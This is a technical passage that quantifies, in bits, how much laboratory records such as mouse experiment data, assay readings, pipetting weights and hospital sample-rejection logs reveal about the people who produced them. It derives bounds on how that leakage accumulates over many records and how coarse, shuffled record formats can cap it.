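Von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, provide such shares. Four experimenters at each of three laboratories in Germany and Switzerland ran the same experiment, mostly with 24 mice each, half from one strain and half from another. The team analysed ten measures, including time spent in a lit compartment, nest building and stress hormones in droppings. The formula for converting a share of variance gives these upper limits:

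| Source of variation | Share of variance | Most that one measurement reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter, median of the ten measures | 5 percent | 0.037 bits |
| Experimenter, highest of the ten measures | 27 percent | 0.23 bits |
| Laboratory, median of the ten measures | 25 percent | 0.21 bits |

The highest figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 97 percent. The median of 5 percent may overstate the experimenter's effect, because each experimenter tested a separate batch of mice at a different time. It therefore includes any differences in noise, temperature or the mice themselves.

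It may also understate what a well-informed observer could learn. The 5 percent is a share of all variation, including differences between laboratories and strains, which an observer who knows the laboratory and strain can exclude. Unexplained differences between individual mice had a median share of 47 percent. If only those and the experimenter's 5 percent remained, the experimenter's share would be 9.6 percent and the limit would be 0.07 bits. This figure is rough because the medians come from different measures.

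The laboratory's 0.21 bits mostly concern buildings, cages and routines. They help identify the person because each of the 12 experimenters worked at only one laboratory, but they reveal little about how anyone behaves. The same is true of the differences between the two facilities that processed plague bacteria.

*Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies With Laboratory Mice* (Nigri, Åhlgren and colleagues, 2022) did more to separate the experimenter's effect from the laboratory's. A 25-year-old woman and a 49-year-old man each tested mice in both Zurich and Helsinki, which yielded 526 behavioural measures. The team put the experimenter's impact at 5 to 10 percent, against 70 percent for the mouse strain. If these are shares of variance, the experimenter's share is equivalent to between 0.04 and 0.08 bits. This conversion is loose because Nigri and colleagues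 were describing how much the experimenter affected agreement about differences between strains.

In von Kortzfleisch and colleagues' data, the experimenter influenced measures of anxiety and activity more than measures of motor performance, such as how long a mouse stayed on a rotating rod. The researchers suggest that experimenters may matter more in studies where they handle the animals extensively. This could explain why the experimenter had a much larger effect than other factors in the archive of pain tests but only a modest effect in the later experiments.

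Mouse data may reveal an experimenter's traits as well as their identity. Richter cites research in which results depended on the experimenter's sex and on how familiar the animals were with that person. A system trained on such results could in principle learn something about the experimenter from a mouse's behaviour.

### A vaccine test with two analysts

Handling differences can also be large when no animal is involved. *Qualification of a quantitative stability indicating potency assay for mRNA-LNP vaccine candidates* (Bzami, Estrada and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how much of the target protein cells produce after receiving an mRNA vaccine. Analysts grow cells, add the vaccine, extract the protein and measure it on a plate, so they have many chances to do things differently. Two analysts tested samples at 50, 100 and 200 percent of the strength of a standard. Differences between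 the analysts accounted for 50 percent of the variance, which converts to 0.5 bits per measurement, more than ten times the median for the mouse experimenters.

Two people are too few to estimate precisely how much analysts vary in general. If analysts' biases follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for their share of the variance runs from under 10 percent to over 99 percent. The best estimate for a larger group of analysts is therefore 0.5 bits, but it has almost no precision.

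The leakage was probably lower for the two actual analysts. Two people picked at random show, on average, only half the variance of the group they come from, so the statistical method doubles the observed variance. Without that correction, the two analysts' potency measurements differed by about 20 percent. If they did equal amounts of work, one measurement would give about 0.3 bits of information on which of them made it, and an observer would guess correctly about three times in four.

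The observer must also know the sample's true strength, because a high reading could come from a strong sample or from an analyst who tends to read high. Bzami and colleagues could tell these apart because they had prepared the samples themselves. If the true strengths were unknown and followed a bell curve with the same spread as the three test samples, the analysts' share of the total variance would fall from 50 percent to about 5 percent, and the limit would fall to 0.037 bits.

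Researchers usually measure things they don't already know, so a handling bias is most likely to show up in records of standards, control samples and repeated measurements, where the true value is known or at least constant. Laboratories include these to check their own work.

### Pipetting

Pipetting is among the most common manual tasks in a laboratory, and researchers can measure it precisely by weighing the liquid. In *A Real-Life Reproducibility Assessment for NMR Metabolomics* (Stavarache, Nicolescu and colleagues, 2022), 19 operators each pipetted and weighed water 240 times. Half of the volumes were 0.1 millilitres and half were 0.9 millilitres. For half of the measurements at each volume, the operator changed the plastic tip every time.

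This study has 4,560 measurements from 19 people, but its adjusted figures can't be used to calculate the share of variance between operators. The team divided each set of 60 measurements by its own average to remove errors from the eight pipettes and three balances. This made everyone's average exactly 100 percent, which also removed any consistent tendency to draw too much or too little.

The adjusted figures still show how steady each person was. Excluding obvious accidents, eight of the 19 operators varied by less than 2 percent, and three by 4 percent or more. Steadiness alone can help identify someone. If two equally busy operators' results follow bell curves with the same average, but one has twice the spread of the other, a single pipetting reveals 0.13 bits about which of them did it.

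Steadiness was also a clue to experience. Six of the 19 operators were students, including the three least steady, who each varied by 4 percent or more. In this group, knowing whether someone varied that much provides 0.31 of the 0.90 bits needed to tell whether they were a student. An observer would need many pipettings by the same person to measure steadiness, and three unsteady students are weak evidence about students elsewhere.

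The volume was more than 10 percent off in 76 of the 4,560 pipettings (1.7 percent). Stavarache and colleagues attribute these accidents, which resemble logged errors, to causes such as a distracted operator or someone opening a door.

How a laboratory reports a result affects how much the operator's handling shows in it. Stavarache and colleagues had several operators prepare samples from one pool of urine. When they measured creatinine, a natural waste product, relative to a reference chemical that the operator had pipetted in, 7.7 percent of the results varied by more than 10 percent. When they measured citrate relative to creatinine instead, every result stayed within 4 percent. Both substances were already in the urine, so adding slightly too much or too little urine changes them by the same proportion and the error cancels out.

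Training can also reduce handling differences. In *Application-Specific Measurement Uncertainty Software for Measuring Enrofloxacin Residue in Aquatic Products*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 20 technicians with a phone app that guides them through a test for antibiotic residues in fish. Before and after the training, each technician pipetted 100 and 1,000 microlitres ten times each. The average spread of one person's pipetting fell from 4.10 to 1.79 percent at 100 microlitres and from 2.52 to 1.08 percent at 1,000. Variation between technicians fell from 18.7 to 9.0 percent. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

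Precision can improve without reducing leakage. The limit in bits depends on the differences between people relative to the noise in each person's own work. If training halves both, the operators' share of the variance stays the same, and so does the limit. The technicians' figures each fell by slightly more than half. These figures can't be combined into a share of variance, because the variation between technicians may describe the whole test instead of the pipetting alone. But they give no reason to think that the training made individual technicians harder to recognise.

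The training also made all 20 technicians steadier at 100 microlitres, and their spreads before and after barely overlapped. If the spreads follow bell curves, someone who saw the volumes of ten pipettings by one technician could tell with about 98 percent accuracy whether that person had been trained yet. That is nearly 0.9 bits of information out of a possible 1. Most laboratory records don't store the volume of each pipetting, so they would not allow this inference.

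### Rejected blood samples

Hospital laboratories record the samples they reject, so they have large error logs. The operators here are mainly the people who draw the blood, often ward nurses. None of the three logs below identifies them, but each shows when the rejections happened, so we can calculate how much an error reveals about the shift or time of day.

In *Evaluation of Pre-Analytical Performance Using IFCC Quality Indicators, Six Sigma Metrics*, Alonaizan, Alenaizan and colleagues (2026) analysed 845,647 sets of tests from one year at a hospital in Riyadh. The laboratory rejected 10,783 of them, about three quarters because of haemolysis (burst red blood cells). The mix of seven error types hardly changed between shifts. For example, haemolysis accounted for 74.6 percent of rejections in the morning, 78.6 percent in the evening and 76.8 percent at night.

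Their counts give a mutual information between shift and error type of 0.0020 bits per rejection, out of the 1.43 bits needed to identify the shift. Subtracting the excess expected by chance leaves 0.0012 bits. That may still be too high, because the correction treats each test as independent, but one bad tube can cause several rejected tests. If the average rejected tube accounted for two or three tests, chance could explain nearly all of the 0.0020 bits.

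A log from Istanbul shows a clearer pattern. In *Can Time Determine Preanalytical Quality?*, Dündar, Özbek and colleagues (2026) divided the day into six four-hour periods and counted accepted as well as rejected samples. The laboratory rejected 1.98 percent of samples between 04:00 and 08:00 but only 0.45 percent between 08:00 and 12:00. The rejection flag therefore reveals 0.0013 bits per sample about the time of day. The type of error reveals another 0.11 bits for each rejected sample, mainly because clotted samples were common before 08:00 and rare from then until 16:00. Because rejections are rare, the flag and the error type together reveal only about 0.002 bits per sample.

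Some flags have nothing to do with how anyone handled a sample. In *Partitioning All-Cause Pre-Analytical Laboratory Rejections*, Arain, Alhawil and colleagues (2026) examined 35,476 rejections at Al Rass General Hospital in Saudi Arabia to determine whether the laboratory would have rejected a perfect sample for the same reason. It would have in 43.7 percent of cases, for instance because a reagent had run out. These cases made up 46.6 percent of rejections in the morning but about a third in the evening and at night. The kind of rejection therefore gives about 0.01 bits of information on the shift, but part of that information concerns the supply of reagents.

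| Log | What the observer sees | What it helps to reveal | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh | Type of error | Which of three shifts | 0.0012 bits per rejection |
| Istanbul | Whether the laboratory rejected the sample | Which of six four-hour periods | 0.0013 bits per sample |
| Istanbul | Type of error | Which of six four-hour periods | 0.11 bits per rejection |
| Al Rass | Whether a perfect sample would also have failed | Which of three shifts | 0.01 bits per rejection |

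These figures describe shifts and times, and averaging over everyone on a shift can hide differences between individuals. Suppose each shift has two equally busy blood collectors, one whose rejected samples are always haemolysed and one whose rejected samples are always clotted. The type of error then reveals nothing about the shift but a full bit about which of the two collectors drew the blood. If everyone works only one shift, the metadata leaks at least as much about the person as about the shift, and possibly far more.

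Differences between shifts may also come from the patients. In Istanbul, knowing whether the laboratory rejected a sample reveals 0.0030 bits about which of four kinds of unit sent it, compared with 0.0013 bits about the time of day. Intensive care had a rejection rate of 5.13 percent between 04:00 and 08:00. Dündar and colleagues explain that staff do many routine blood draws during those hours on very ill patients whose veins are hard to reach. Comparing only samples from the same kind of unit still leaves 0.0012 bits about the time of day, so the mix of units explains little of that figure. The cause within each unit could still be the patients, the staff or the workload.

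For a model of human behaviour, the pattern across the whole log may matter more than any single flag. A system trained on the Istanbul log could learn that errors in hospital samples peak between 04:00 and 08:00, which is useful knowledge about the organisation even if the system misunderstands the cause. It might also infer that people are careless when tired, but the outpatient clinics make that inference shaky. Dedicated staff draw most of the blood there, and the rejection rate was about 0.2 percent both between 04:00 and 08:00 and in the following four hours, although it was 1.1 percent between midnight and 04:00.

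### Error logs without names

None of these three logs records who made each error, which would be the most useful information for this question. Arain and colleagues found that urgent samples failed half as often as routine ones, 1.25 percent against 2.51 percent. They suggested that more experienced staff might be taking the urgent samples, but couldn't check because their data did not identify individual collectors. Dündar and colleagues also had no information about staff experience, training or workload.

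An error log without names can still leak information about who made the errors, though researchers can't use it to measure how much. As in the earlier example of start times and a staff roster, a system that received both the log and a duty roster could connect many errors to a small group of people. To measure the leakage directly, a laboratory would need to count each collector's errors by type, along with how many samples each person took and from which wards. Without the ward, a nurse in intensive care would appear personally prone to producing clotted samples, when clotting was the most common reason for rejecting samples from the whole unit.

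## How leakage grows over thousands of experiments

How the leakage of many records combines into a total, called composition, depends heavily on which secret is being leaked. A thousand records by one person all concern the same identity, but whether that person was tired is a separate fact for each record.

A single measurement reveals at most 0.037 bits about who made it if operators account for 5 percent of the variance, as they did for the median measure in von Kortzfleisch and colleagues' mouse experiments.

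### Adding up single records

The simplest estimate of the total is the sum. It is a valid upper limit when the records are conditionally independent, which means that an observer who already knows the secret gets no help from one record in predicting another. For records R₁ to Rₙ,

I(S;R₁,…,Rₙ) ≤ I(S;R₁) + … + I(S;Rₙ)

With two records, the second adds H(R₂|R₁) − H(R₂|S,R₁) to what the first revealed about S. Because the records are conditionally independent given S, the last term equals H(R₂|S). H(R₂|R₁) cannot exceed H(R₂), so the second record adds at most H(R₂) − H(R₂|S), which is I(S;R₂).

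The same rule holds for maximal leakage, but not for min-entropy leakage, where records that each leak zero bits can leak information together. In the earlier example where operator A runs 27 of every 30 experiments, a single error flag has zero min-entropy leakage because A remains the best guess. If the same person made all the records, A is still the best guess after two flags in a row, but D is the best guess after three.

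The sum soon becomes useless as a bound. At 0.037 bits each, 117 records add up to more than the 4.32 bits needed to identify one of 20 operators, and 1,000 records add up to 37 bits. Wu, Issa and colleagues (2021) call this additive bound the "weak" composition theorem in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, because the sum generally goes to infinity while the true leakage stays below a fixed limit.

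### How fast an identity comes out

Wu and colleagues proved how quickly the leakage approaches that ceiling. Their theorem applies to a fixed secret with finitely many possible values and to conditionally independent records from the same channel. The uncertainty remaining after n records eventually shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ⁿᶜ, apart from factors that change much more slowly. The rate C is the Chernoff information between the two operators who are hardest to tell apart.

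Chernoff information measures how easily repeated records distinguish two rows of a channel table. If P(r) and Q(r) are the probabilities of record r for the two operators, it is

C(P,Q) = −log₂ min Σ P(r)^λ · Q(r)^(1−λ)

where the sum runs over records and the minimum is over all λ between 0 and 1. Two identical rows give a sum of 1 and a Chernoff information of zero, so no number of records can separate those operators. If the operators never produce the same record, the sum is zero and C is infinite, because one record settles the matter.

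For error rates of 1 and 4 percent, the sum is

0.01^λ · 0.04^(1−λ) + 0.99^λ · 0.96^(1−λ)

It is smallest, at 0.9948, when λ is about 0.44, so C is 0.0075 bits per record. The remaining uncertainty therefore eventually halves about every 133 records. An observer has the most trouble telling the operators apart when about 2.2 percent of the records have flags, because that share is equally unlikely for either operator. The probability of such a result falls at the rate C.

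In the earlier example with four equally busy operators, A, B and C all make errors in 1 percent of their runs and D in 4 percent. No number of flags can separate A, B and C, so the ceiling isn't the 2 bits needed to name the operator but the 0.81 bits needed to tell whether it was D. Suppose the observer knows that one person made all the records:

| Number of records | Sum of the single-record figures | Actual leakage |
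|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 bits | 0.057 bits |
| 100 | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 1,000 | 6.0 bits | 0.81 bits |

After 1,000 records, the observer misjudges whether the operator was D about once in 2,000 attempts, and 0.002 bits of uncertainty remain.

Wu and colleagues found the same rate for mutual information, channel capacity and maximal leakage, although the three measures have different ceilings. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) extends this result to a wide class of measures that includes min-entropy leakage and leakage defined by gain functions. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal for a single record but hardly affects how fast the last uncertainty disappears.

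These are averages, and a further release can leave a particular observer less certain. Taylor and colleagues describe a survey in which people report whether they have a criminal record, and one answer in six is reversed at random. Half of the participants have a record. After a published "no", the probability that the person has no record is 83 percent, but if a second, independent release of the same answer is "yes", it returns to 50 percent.

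The rate in the theorem may also apply only after a very large number of records. If two of the operators had error rates of 1.0 and 1.1 percent, the observer might rule out everyone else fairly early, but the remaining uncertainty would eventually halve only every 58,000 records. Wu and colleagues warn that their upper and lower bounds are often far apart for moderate numbers of records, so a designer who wants a certified bound for 1,000 records needs a separate calculation.

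*Quantifying Side-Channel Leakage in Public Metrology Releases* gives an upper bound on an observer's error that holds for any number of records. An observer who knows the channel and must choose among N candidates after seeing n records is wrong with probability at most (N − 1) · 2^(−nC). For bell-curve noise with the same spread for everyone, C in bits is d²/(8 ln 2), where d is the difference between the two closest operators' averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the closest two of 20 operators differ by a tenth of that standard deviation, about 6,000 records are enough to name the right person 99 percent of the time. Because the bound only limits the observer's error from above, a designer can use it to show that identity is exposed but not that it is safe.

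### Lasting traits

More records can always locate a trait such as an operator's average pipetting bias more precisely, but each one helps less than the one before. Suppose operators' averages and the noise both follow bell curves, and operators account for 5 percent of the variance. The average of n measurements by one person contains all the information they hold about that person's bias. Averaging leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by n, so the ratio of the two variances rises from 5/95 to n · 5/95. The leakage about the trait is then

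½ log₂(1 + 0.0526n) bits

| Measurements by one operator | Leakage about the trait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 bits |
| 100 | 1.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 2.9 bits |
| 10,000 | 4.5 bits |
| 100,000 | 6.2 bits |

After 1,000 measurements, the observer's uncertainty about the operator's average is about a seventh of its starting width. The thousandth measurement adds only 0.0007 bits. Every tenfold increase in the number of records adds about 1.7 bits.

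The strength of the trace therefore matters less over many records than for one. If operators accounted for 50 percent of the variance, as the two analysts did in the vaccine test, a single measurement would reveal more than 13 times as much, but after 1,000 measurements the total would be 5.0 bits instead of 2.9.

The formula also tightens the limit on identity. An observer who knows all 20 operators' averages can identify who made a set of measurements only through what the measurements reveal about that person's average. With bell-curve noise, the leakage about identity therefore can't exceed ½ log₂(1 + 0.0526n). After 117 records, this limit is 1.4 bits, while the simple sum has passed 4.32 bits. The limit doesn't reach 4.32 bits until 7,581 records.

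Most laboratories have several operators, each with their own traits. If 20 people share 1,000 labelled runs equally, each person's 50 runs reveal 0.93 bits about their bias. The total is 18.6 bits, compared with 2.9 bits if one person had done all 1,000 runs.

### Many traits and general regularities

Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, found the general pattern for a secret that consists of d continuous quantities. They studied an observer who starts with a prior and updates it after each record, and compared its predictions with those of someone who knew the true values from the start. The observer's total disadvantage grows as

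(d/2) log₂ n + c

where c does not depend on n. As *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* explains, the average of this disadvantage over the prior equals the mutual information between the quantities and the records.

The factor of one half arises because the typical error in an estimate from n records is proportional to 1/√n. The number of values the observer can tell apart therefore grows in proportion to √n, and its logarithm grows as ½ log₂ n. For d separate quantities, the total is d times that amount.

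*From Bayesian Asymptotics to General Large-Scale MIMO Capacity* (2025) gives the constant, which depends on the prior and on the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply a record's probabilities change when the quantity changes. For the pipetting bias, the formula becomes ½ log₂(0.0526n), which is within about 0.01 bits of the exact figure at 1,000 records. The result requires the probabilities to change smoothly and different values of the quantities to produce different records.

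The same law covers general regularities in human behaviour. A yes/no question behaves like an identity with two candidates, but how much people slow down late in a shift is a continuous quantity. If the secret is eight hourly averages, going from 1,000 to 10,000 records adds about 13 bits. For a description of human behaviour with 1,000 adjustable quantities, each tenfold increase in records would add about 1,660 bits, once there were enough records to estimate all of them. The total therefore depends much more on the number of quantities in the description than on the number of records.

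For regularities in how people behave, the number of people can matter more than the number of records. Suppose the secret is the average pipetting bias of people in general, and the records come from 20 operators. Even an observer who knew each operator's average exactly would still be uncertain about the general average, because those 20 people may differ from everyone else by chance. Raising the number of records from 10,000 to 100,000 with the same operators adds only about 0.02 bits, while raising the number of operators to 200 as well adds 1.7 bits. A large archive from a small laboratory may therefore reveal a lot about its staff but little about how people in general vary. Having few operators doesn't protect regularities that are nearly the same in everyone, because each record is then useful whoever made it.

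### States that change from run to run

No single limit caps the total leakage about passing states, because each new state is a new secret. Taylor and colleagues require that, under a reasonable leakage measure, if one pair of secret and record is independent of another, their combined leakage equals the sum of their separate leakages.

Suppose operators are tired in one run out of ten, independently each time, and make errors in 4 percent of runs when tired and 1 percent when rested. An error flag then reveals 0.0031 bits about whether the operator was tired in that run, which adds up to 3.1 bits after 1,000 runs, 31 after 10,000 and about 3,100 after a million. The total keeps growing, but it stays well below the maximum of 0.47 bits per run that a complete record of tiredness would reveal. If operators stayed tired or rested for a whole session of ten runs, that maximum would fall to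 0.047 bits per run.

Maximal leakage shows the same contrast. Suppose a designer can guarantee only that the error rate lies between 0.5 and 10 percent. If the rate can change with every run, the flags from 1,000 runs can leak up to 131 bits about the people involved. If the rate stays the same, only the total number of errors flagged matters, and the limit falls to about 2.9 bits. Proving that something about the operators stays constant therefore reduces the limit on total leakage far more than slightly tightening the limit on each record.

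In *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*, Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues distinguish between learning a secret's current value, its past values and the rule that generates them, which is itself a secret. In their experiments, changing a secret more often sometimes increased leakage, because the changes followed an order that an observer could infer and use to predict later values.

A duty roster could have this effect. If operators are tired after every fourth night, an observer has more chances to detect the cycle as the number of changes grows. The rule behind the cycle has only a few parameters, so the information the records reveal about the rule grows logarithmically, even while the total information about individual nights grows in proportion to the number of nights.

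### When records cannot be linked

The growth laws for identity and traits assume that the observer knows which records come from the same person. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) separates this case from one in which each record may concern a different person. Its example is Crowds, a system that hides who sent a message by passing it between users. Repeated messages from one sender are several observations of the same secret, whereas messages that may come from different senders involve several secrets.

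Suppose a laboratory picks an operator at random for each of 1,000 runs, and the file gives no clue about which runs share an operator. An observer who knows each operator's average can learn up to 0.037 bits about who made each measurement, or 37 bits in total. This is more than the 2.9 bits from 1,000 linked records, but it is spread over 1,000 separate identifications. On average, at least 4.28 of the original 4.32 bits of uncertainty remain about who made each run. Linked records all give information about the same operator, so the observer might eventually identify that person.

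Leaving records unlinked also protects individual traits. If the observer doesn't know the operators' averages beforehand, the overall average of the file reveals only 0.037 bits about any one of the 20 operators' averages, however many records the file contains. The shape of the distribution could in principle reveal the set of 20 averages, but not which operator each belongs to. When operators account for only 5 percent of the variance, their individual distributions overlap so much that recovering the set would probably take an enormous number of records.

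Records may remain linked after names are deleted. A stable badge number links all of a person's records, and consecutive runs on the same instrument probably share an operator. If an observer can group runs into sessions of ten, each session reveals up to 0.31 bits about who was working, about eight times as much as a single record. An observer can learn general regularities without linking any records, as the pooled timings showed.

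### When records depend on each other

Real records are rarely conditionally independent, partly because they repeat information. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) points out that a program that always prints the last bit of a secret leaks the same bit however often it runs, while a password checker can reveal more with each new guess. Similarly, a username copied into five fields of a file leaks no more than a single copy would.

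Shared disturbances also reduce the total leakage. Suppose operators account for 5 percent of the variance, session-long conditions for 15 percent, and independent noise for 80 percent. If an operator makes 1,000 measurements in 100 sessions of ten, the measurements reveal 2.3 bits about the operator's bias, instead of the 2.9 they would reveal if all the other variation were independent. If the operator makes all 1,000 in one session, the measurements reveal only 0.21 bits, because the observer can't separate the operator's bias from the conditions in that session.

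In other cases, dependence makes the total larger than the sum. Suppose two analysts measure samples of unknown strength. The strength accounts for 90 percent of the variance in their readings, and the analyst's bias and the noise account for 5 percent each. One reading reveals 0.037 bits about that analyst's bias, so readings of two different samples reveal 0.074 bits about the two biases. But if both analysts measure the same sample, subtracting one reading from the other cancels out the sample's strength, and the two readings together reveal 0.52 bits, seven times the sum. Laboratories often have several people measure the same material to check consistency, which also exposes their biases.

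The chain rule always gives the correct total, whatever the dependence. It adds what each record reveals to an observer who already has all the earlier ones:

I(S;R₁,…,Rₙ) = I(S;R₁) + I(S;R₂|R₁) + … + I(S;Rₙ|R₁,…,Rₙ₋₁)

The later terms are hard to estimate because there are so many possible histories. If the designer knows how the records depend on each other, a bound may be easier to find. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks*, derived such a bound for records that form a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities directly influence others.

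Suppose an operator affects the error flags only by mixing a reagent well or badly at the start of a session. Operators A, B and C mix it badly in 1 percent of sessions, and D does so in 4 percent. Bad mixing raises the chance of a flag in each run from 1 to 50 percent. The first flag can improve guesses about the operator by a factor of 1.015, and the second can improve guesses about the mixing by a factor of 1.49. The product, 1.51, limits the leakage about the operator from both flags to 0.60 bits. Makur and Singh subtract a term that reflects how often the mixing turns out the same whoever the operator is, which lowers the limit to 0.052 bits.

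In this simple case, the data-processing rule gives an even tighter bound. Every flag depends on the operator only through the mixing, so the whole session leaks at most 0.043 bits, however many runs it contains. Makur and Singh's method is more useful for larger networks with no single bottleneck, although they proved it only for channels that meet certain conditions.

Leakage can also grow logarithmically under some kinds of dependence between records. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (2014) extends Clarke and Barron's result to records that depend on earlier ones or whose probabilities change over time, provided that the average Fisher information per record behaves regularly as the records accumulate. The single long session does not meet this condition, because further measurements soon add almost no information about the operator.

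### When the system chooses the next experiment

Unlike a system that trains on a fixed archive, a system that runs a laboratory can choose each experiment based on earlier records, which researchers call adaptive composition. Even a choice made for purely scientific reasons can produce records that reveal more about the staff.

*Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) gives an example of how much this can matter. Someone writes a secret bit on paper, puts it in one of N envelopes, and puts a note in each of the others identifying that envelope. An observer who reads the first note needs to open at most two envelopes, while one who ignores the notes and opens the envelopes in a fixed order may need to open N − 1.

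If a secret bit is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 envelopes, opening one chosen in advance reveals only 0.001 bits about it on average. An observer who uses the first opening to choose the second learns the whole bit from two openings, not the 0.002 bits that adding the averages would suggest. Similarly, a laboratory instrument file might reveal little about the operator except the number of the notebook page the operator signed.

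Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019) proved in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* that if the maximal leakage of step i is at most kᵢ for every possible set of earlier results, the total is at most k₁ + … + kₙ, however the system chooses each step. The proof relies on the fact that maximal leakage depends on the prior only through which values of the secret are possible. Earlier records change the observer's probabilities and may rule out some values, but neither can raise the limit for the next step. A mutual information figure calculated from the original probabilities may be too low for the new ones.

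The designer must therefore consider every experiment the system can request. If the error rate always lies between 0.5 and 10 percent, each flag adds at most 0.13 bits. If the system can request a procedure that some people fail half the time, that limit rises to 0.58 bits, even if the system has never used the procedure. A designer who adds noise to the records can sum the limits for each step in the same way.

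Even when total leakage is low, a particular set of records may leak much more than the average. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) gives a limit on how often this happens. If the total maximal leakage is L bits, the chance that the records' pointwise leakage exceeds L + log₂(1/δ) bits is at most δ. For example, with a total of 1 bit, the chance that pointwise leakage exceeds 11 bits is at most one in 1,024.

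Choosing experiments adaptively often changes how fast a system learns but not how much it can eventually learn. Boreale and Pampaloni proved that adaptive and fixed strategies have the same maximum leakage over unlimited steps. If two values of the secret give the same probabilities of results in every available experiment, no strategy can tell them apart. They also proved that a fixed plan can match an adaptive strategy if it repeats each kind of experiment as many times as the adaptive strategy has steps. A fixed plan of 3,000 steps can therefore learn at least as much about an unchanging secret as an adaptive system can learn in 100 steps with a menu of 30 experiments. This assumes that the results are independent once the secret and the experiments are known, so it doesn't cover operators who get tired or learn from practice.

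*Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design* (Paninski, 2005) analyses a strategy for measuring continuous traits that always chooses the experiment expected to reveal the most. If people's responses change smoothly with the experiment, the variance of the estimate after n experiments still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does with randomly chosen experiments, but it is usually lower. Cutting the variance to a quarter adds 1 bit to the total leakage, which still grows logarithmically with n.

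The exception is a response with a sharp threshold. Suppose an operator always skips a waiting step if it is longer than a personal limit, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 64 minutes. A system could set the wait to 32 minutes, then to 16 or 48, halving the range each time. Six runs would locate the limit to within a minute and reveal 6 bits. With randomly chosen waiting times, it would take about 126 runs to narrow the range to an average of one minute. Real people's limits vary from day to day, and the rapid gains stop once the remaining range is about as wide as that variation.

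### Growth by kind of secret

The identity and trait figures here use the measurement with a 5 percent variance share, and the tiredness figures use the error flag. All of these figures assume that the records are conditionally independent and that the experiments are chosen in advance.

| Secret | How the total grows with n records | After 1,000 records | After 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
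| Which of 20 operators made a linked set of records | Levels off at 4.32 bits or less | At most 2.9 bits | At most 4.3 bits |
| Which of 20 operators made each unlinked record | In proportion to n | At most 37 bits | At most 370 bits |
| One operator's lasting trait | ½ log₂(1 + 0.0526n) | 2.9 bits | 4.5 bits |
| The same trait in 20 operators who share the work equally, with labelled records | 10 log₂(1 + 0.00263n) | 18.6 bits | 47.7 bits |
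| Whether the operator was tired in each run | In proportion to n | 3.1 bits | 31 bits |
| A general regularity with a yes/no answer | Levels off at 1 bit or less | At most 1 bit | At most 1 bit |
| A general regularity with d continuous quantities | (d/2) log₂ n plus a constant | Depends on the constant | About 1.7d bits more than after 1,000 |

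## Limiting leakage with coarser and scheduled records

How leakage about identities, traits and passing states grows depends on how operators behave, and a designer can rarely prove much about that. But the designer controls the format of the records. A file with room for only a few different entries can't reveal much about anyone, however distinctive their behaviour. The format can therefore provide a certified bound, an upper limit on leakage proved from stated assumptions.

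### Counting the possible records

A record that can take only K different values leaks at most log₂ K bits about any secret. A clock's precision limits what a timestamp can leak in this way. Doychev's thesis on side channels (unintended clues to what a computer is processing, such as its running time) proves a version of this rule. An observer without the record can pick one of the K values at random and guess the secret as if that value were the record. The pick is right one time in K, so the observer's chance of guessing the secret without the record is at least 1/K of the chance with it. The record therefore can't raise the chance by more than a factor of K.

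A series of n records can take Kⁿ values, so it can leak at most n · log₂ K bits, which is n times the limit for a single record. The limit is much lower if the records are independent and identically distributed given the secret, meaning that each is drawn independently from the same row of the channel table. All orderings of the same records are then equally likely, so only the counts of each value matter. Taylor and colleagues express what an observer learns from repeated records in terms of these counts alone.

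Each of the K counts lies between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)ᴷ possible sets of counts, a standard result that *Information Theoretic Security for Side-Channel Attacks to the Shannon Cipher System* (2018) also uses. The counts add up to n, so the last one follows from the others and the exponent can be K − 1. Taking the logarithm gives

total leakage ≤ (K − 1) · log₂(n + 1) bits

The bound can fail badly if the records are not identically distributed. In *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, Terauchi and Antonopoulos describe a program that stores a secret string of bits and takes a position in the string as input. The bit at that position determines which of two possible running times occurs. For 1,000 runs, the formula would give a limit of 10 bits. But an observer who tries 1,000 different positions learns 1,000 bits, because each run depends on a different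 bit of the secret. A system that chooses its own experiments could do something similar by requesting procedures that each test a different habit of the operator.

### A certified bound for 10,000 runs

Suppose a laboratory logs 10,000 runs and records only two things about each one: which of three shifts it took place in, and whether there was an error. Each record then has six possible values, and the limit on the total depends on what else the designer can guarantee:

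| Guarantee | Most that the log can leak |
|---|---|
| Each record has six possible values | 25,850 bits |
| The order of the records also reveals nothing | 66 bits |
| The records are also independent and identically distributed given the secret | 31 bits |

The formula gives 5 · log₂ 10,001, or about 66 bits. Counting the possible sets of six counts exactly gives 59.5 bits. The last row is the log's maximal leakage when the secret can be any set of six long-run frequencies. It is lower because the counts vary by chance. An error rate of 1 percent averages 100 errors in 10,000 runs but often produces 90 or 110, so the difference between 100 and 101 errors reveals almost nothing about the rate.

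Real operators get tired, learn and change shifts, so a designer may be unable to show that the order of the records reveals nothing. Shuffling the records or releasing only the six counts ensures that it doesn't. The limit of 59.5 bits then holds for any secret, whatever the operators do, including deliberately causing errors to send a message.

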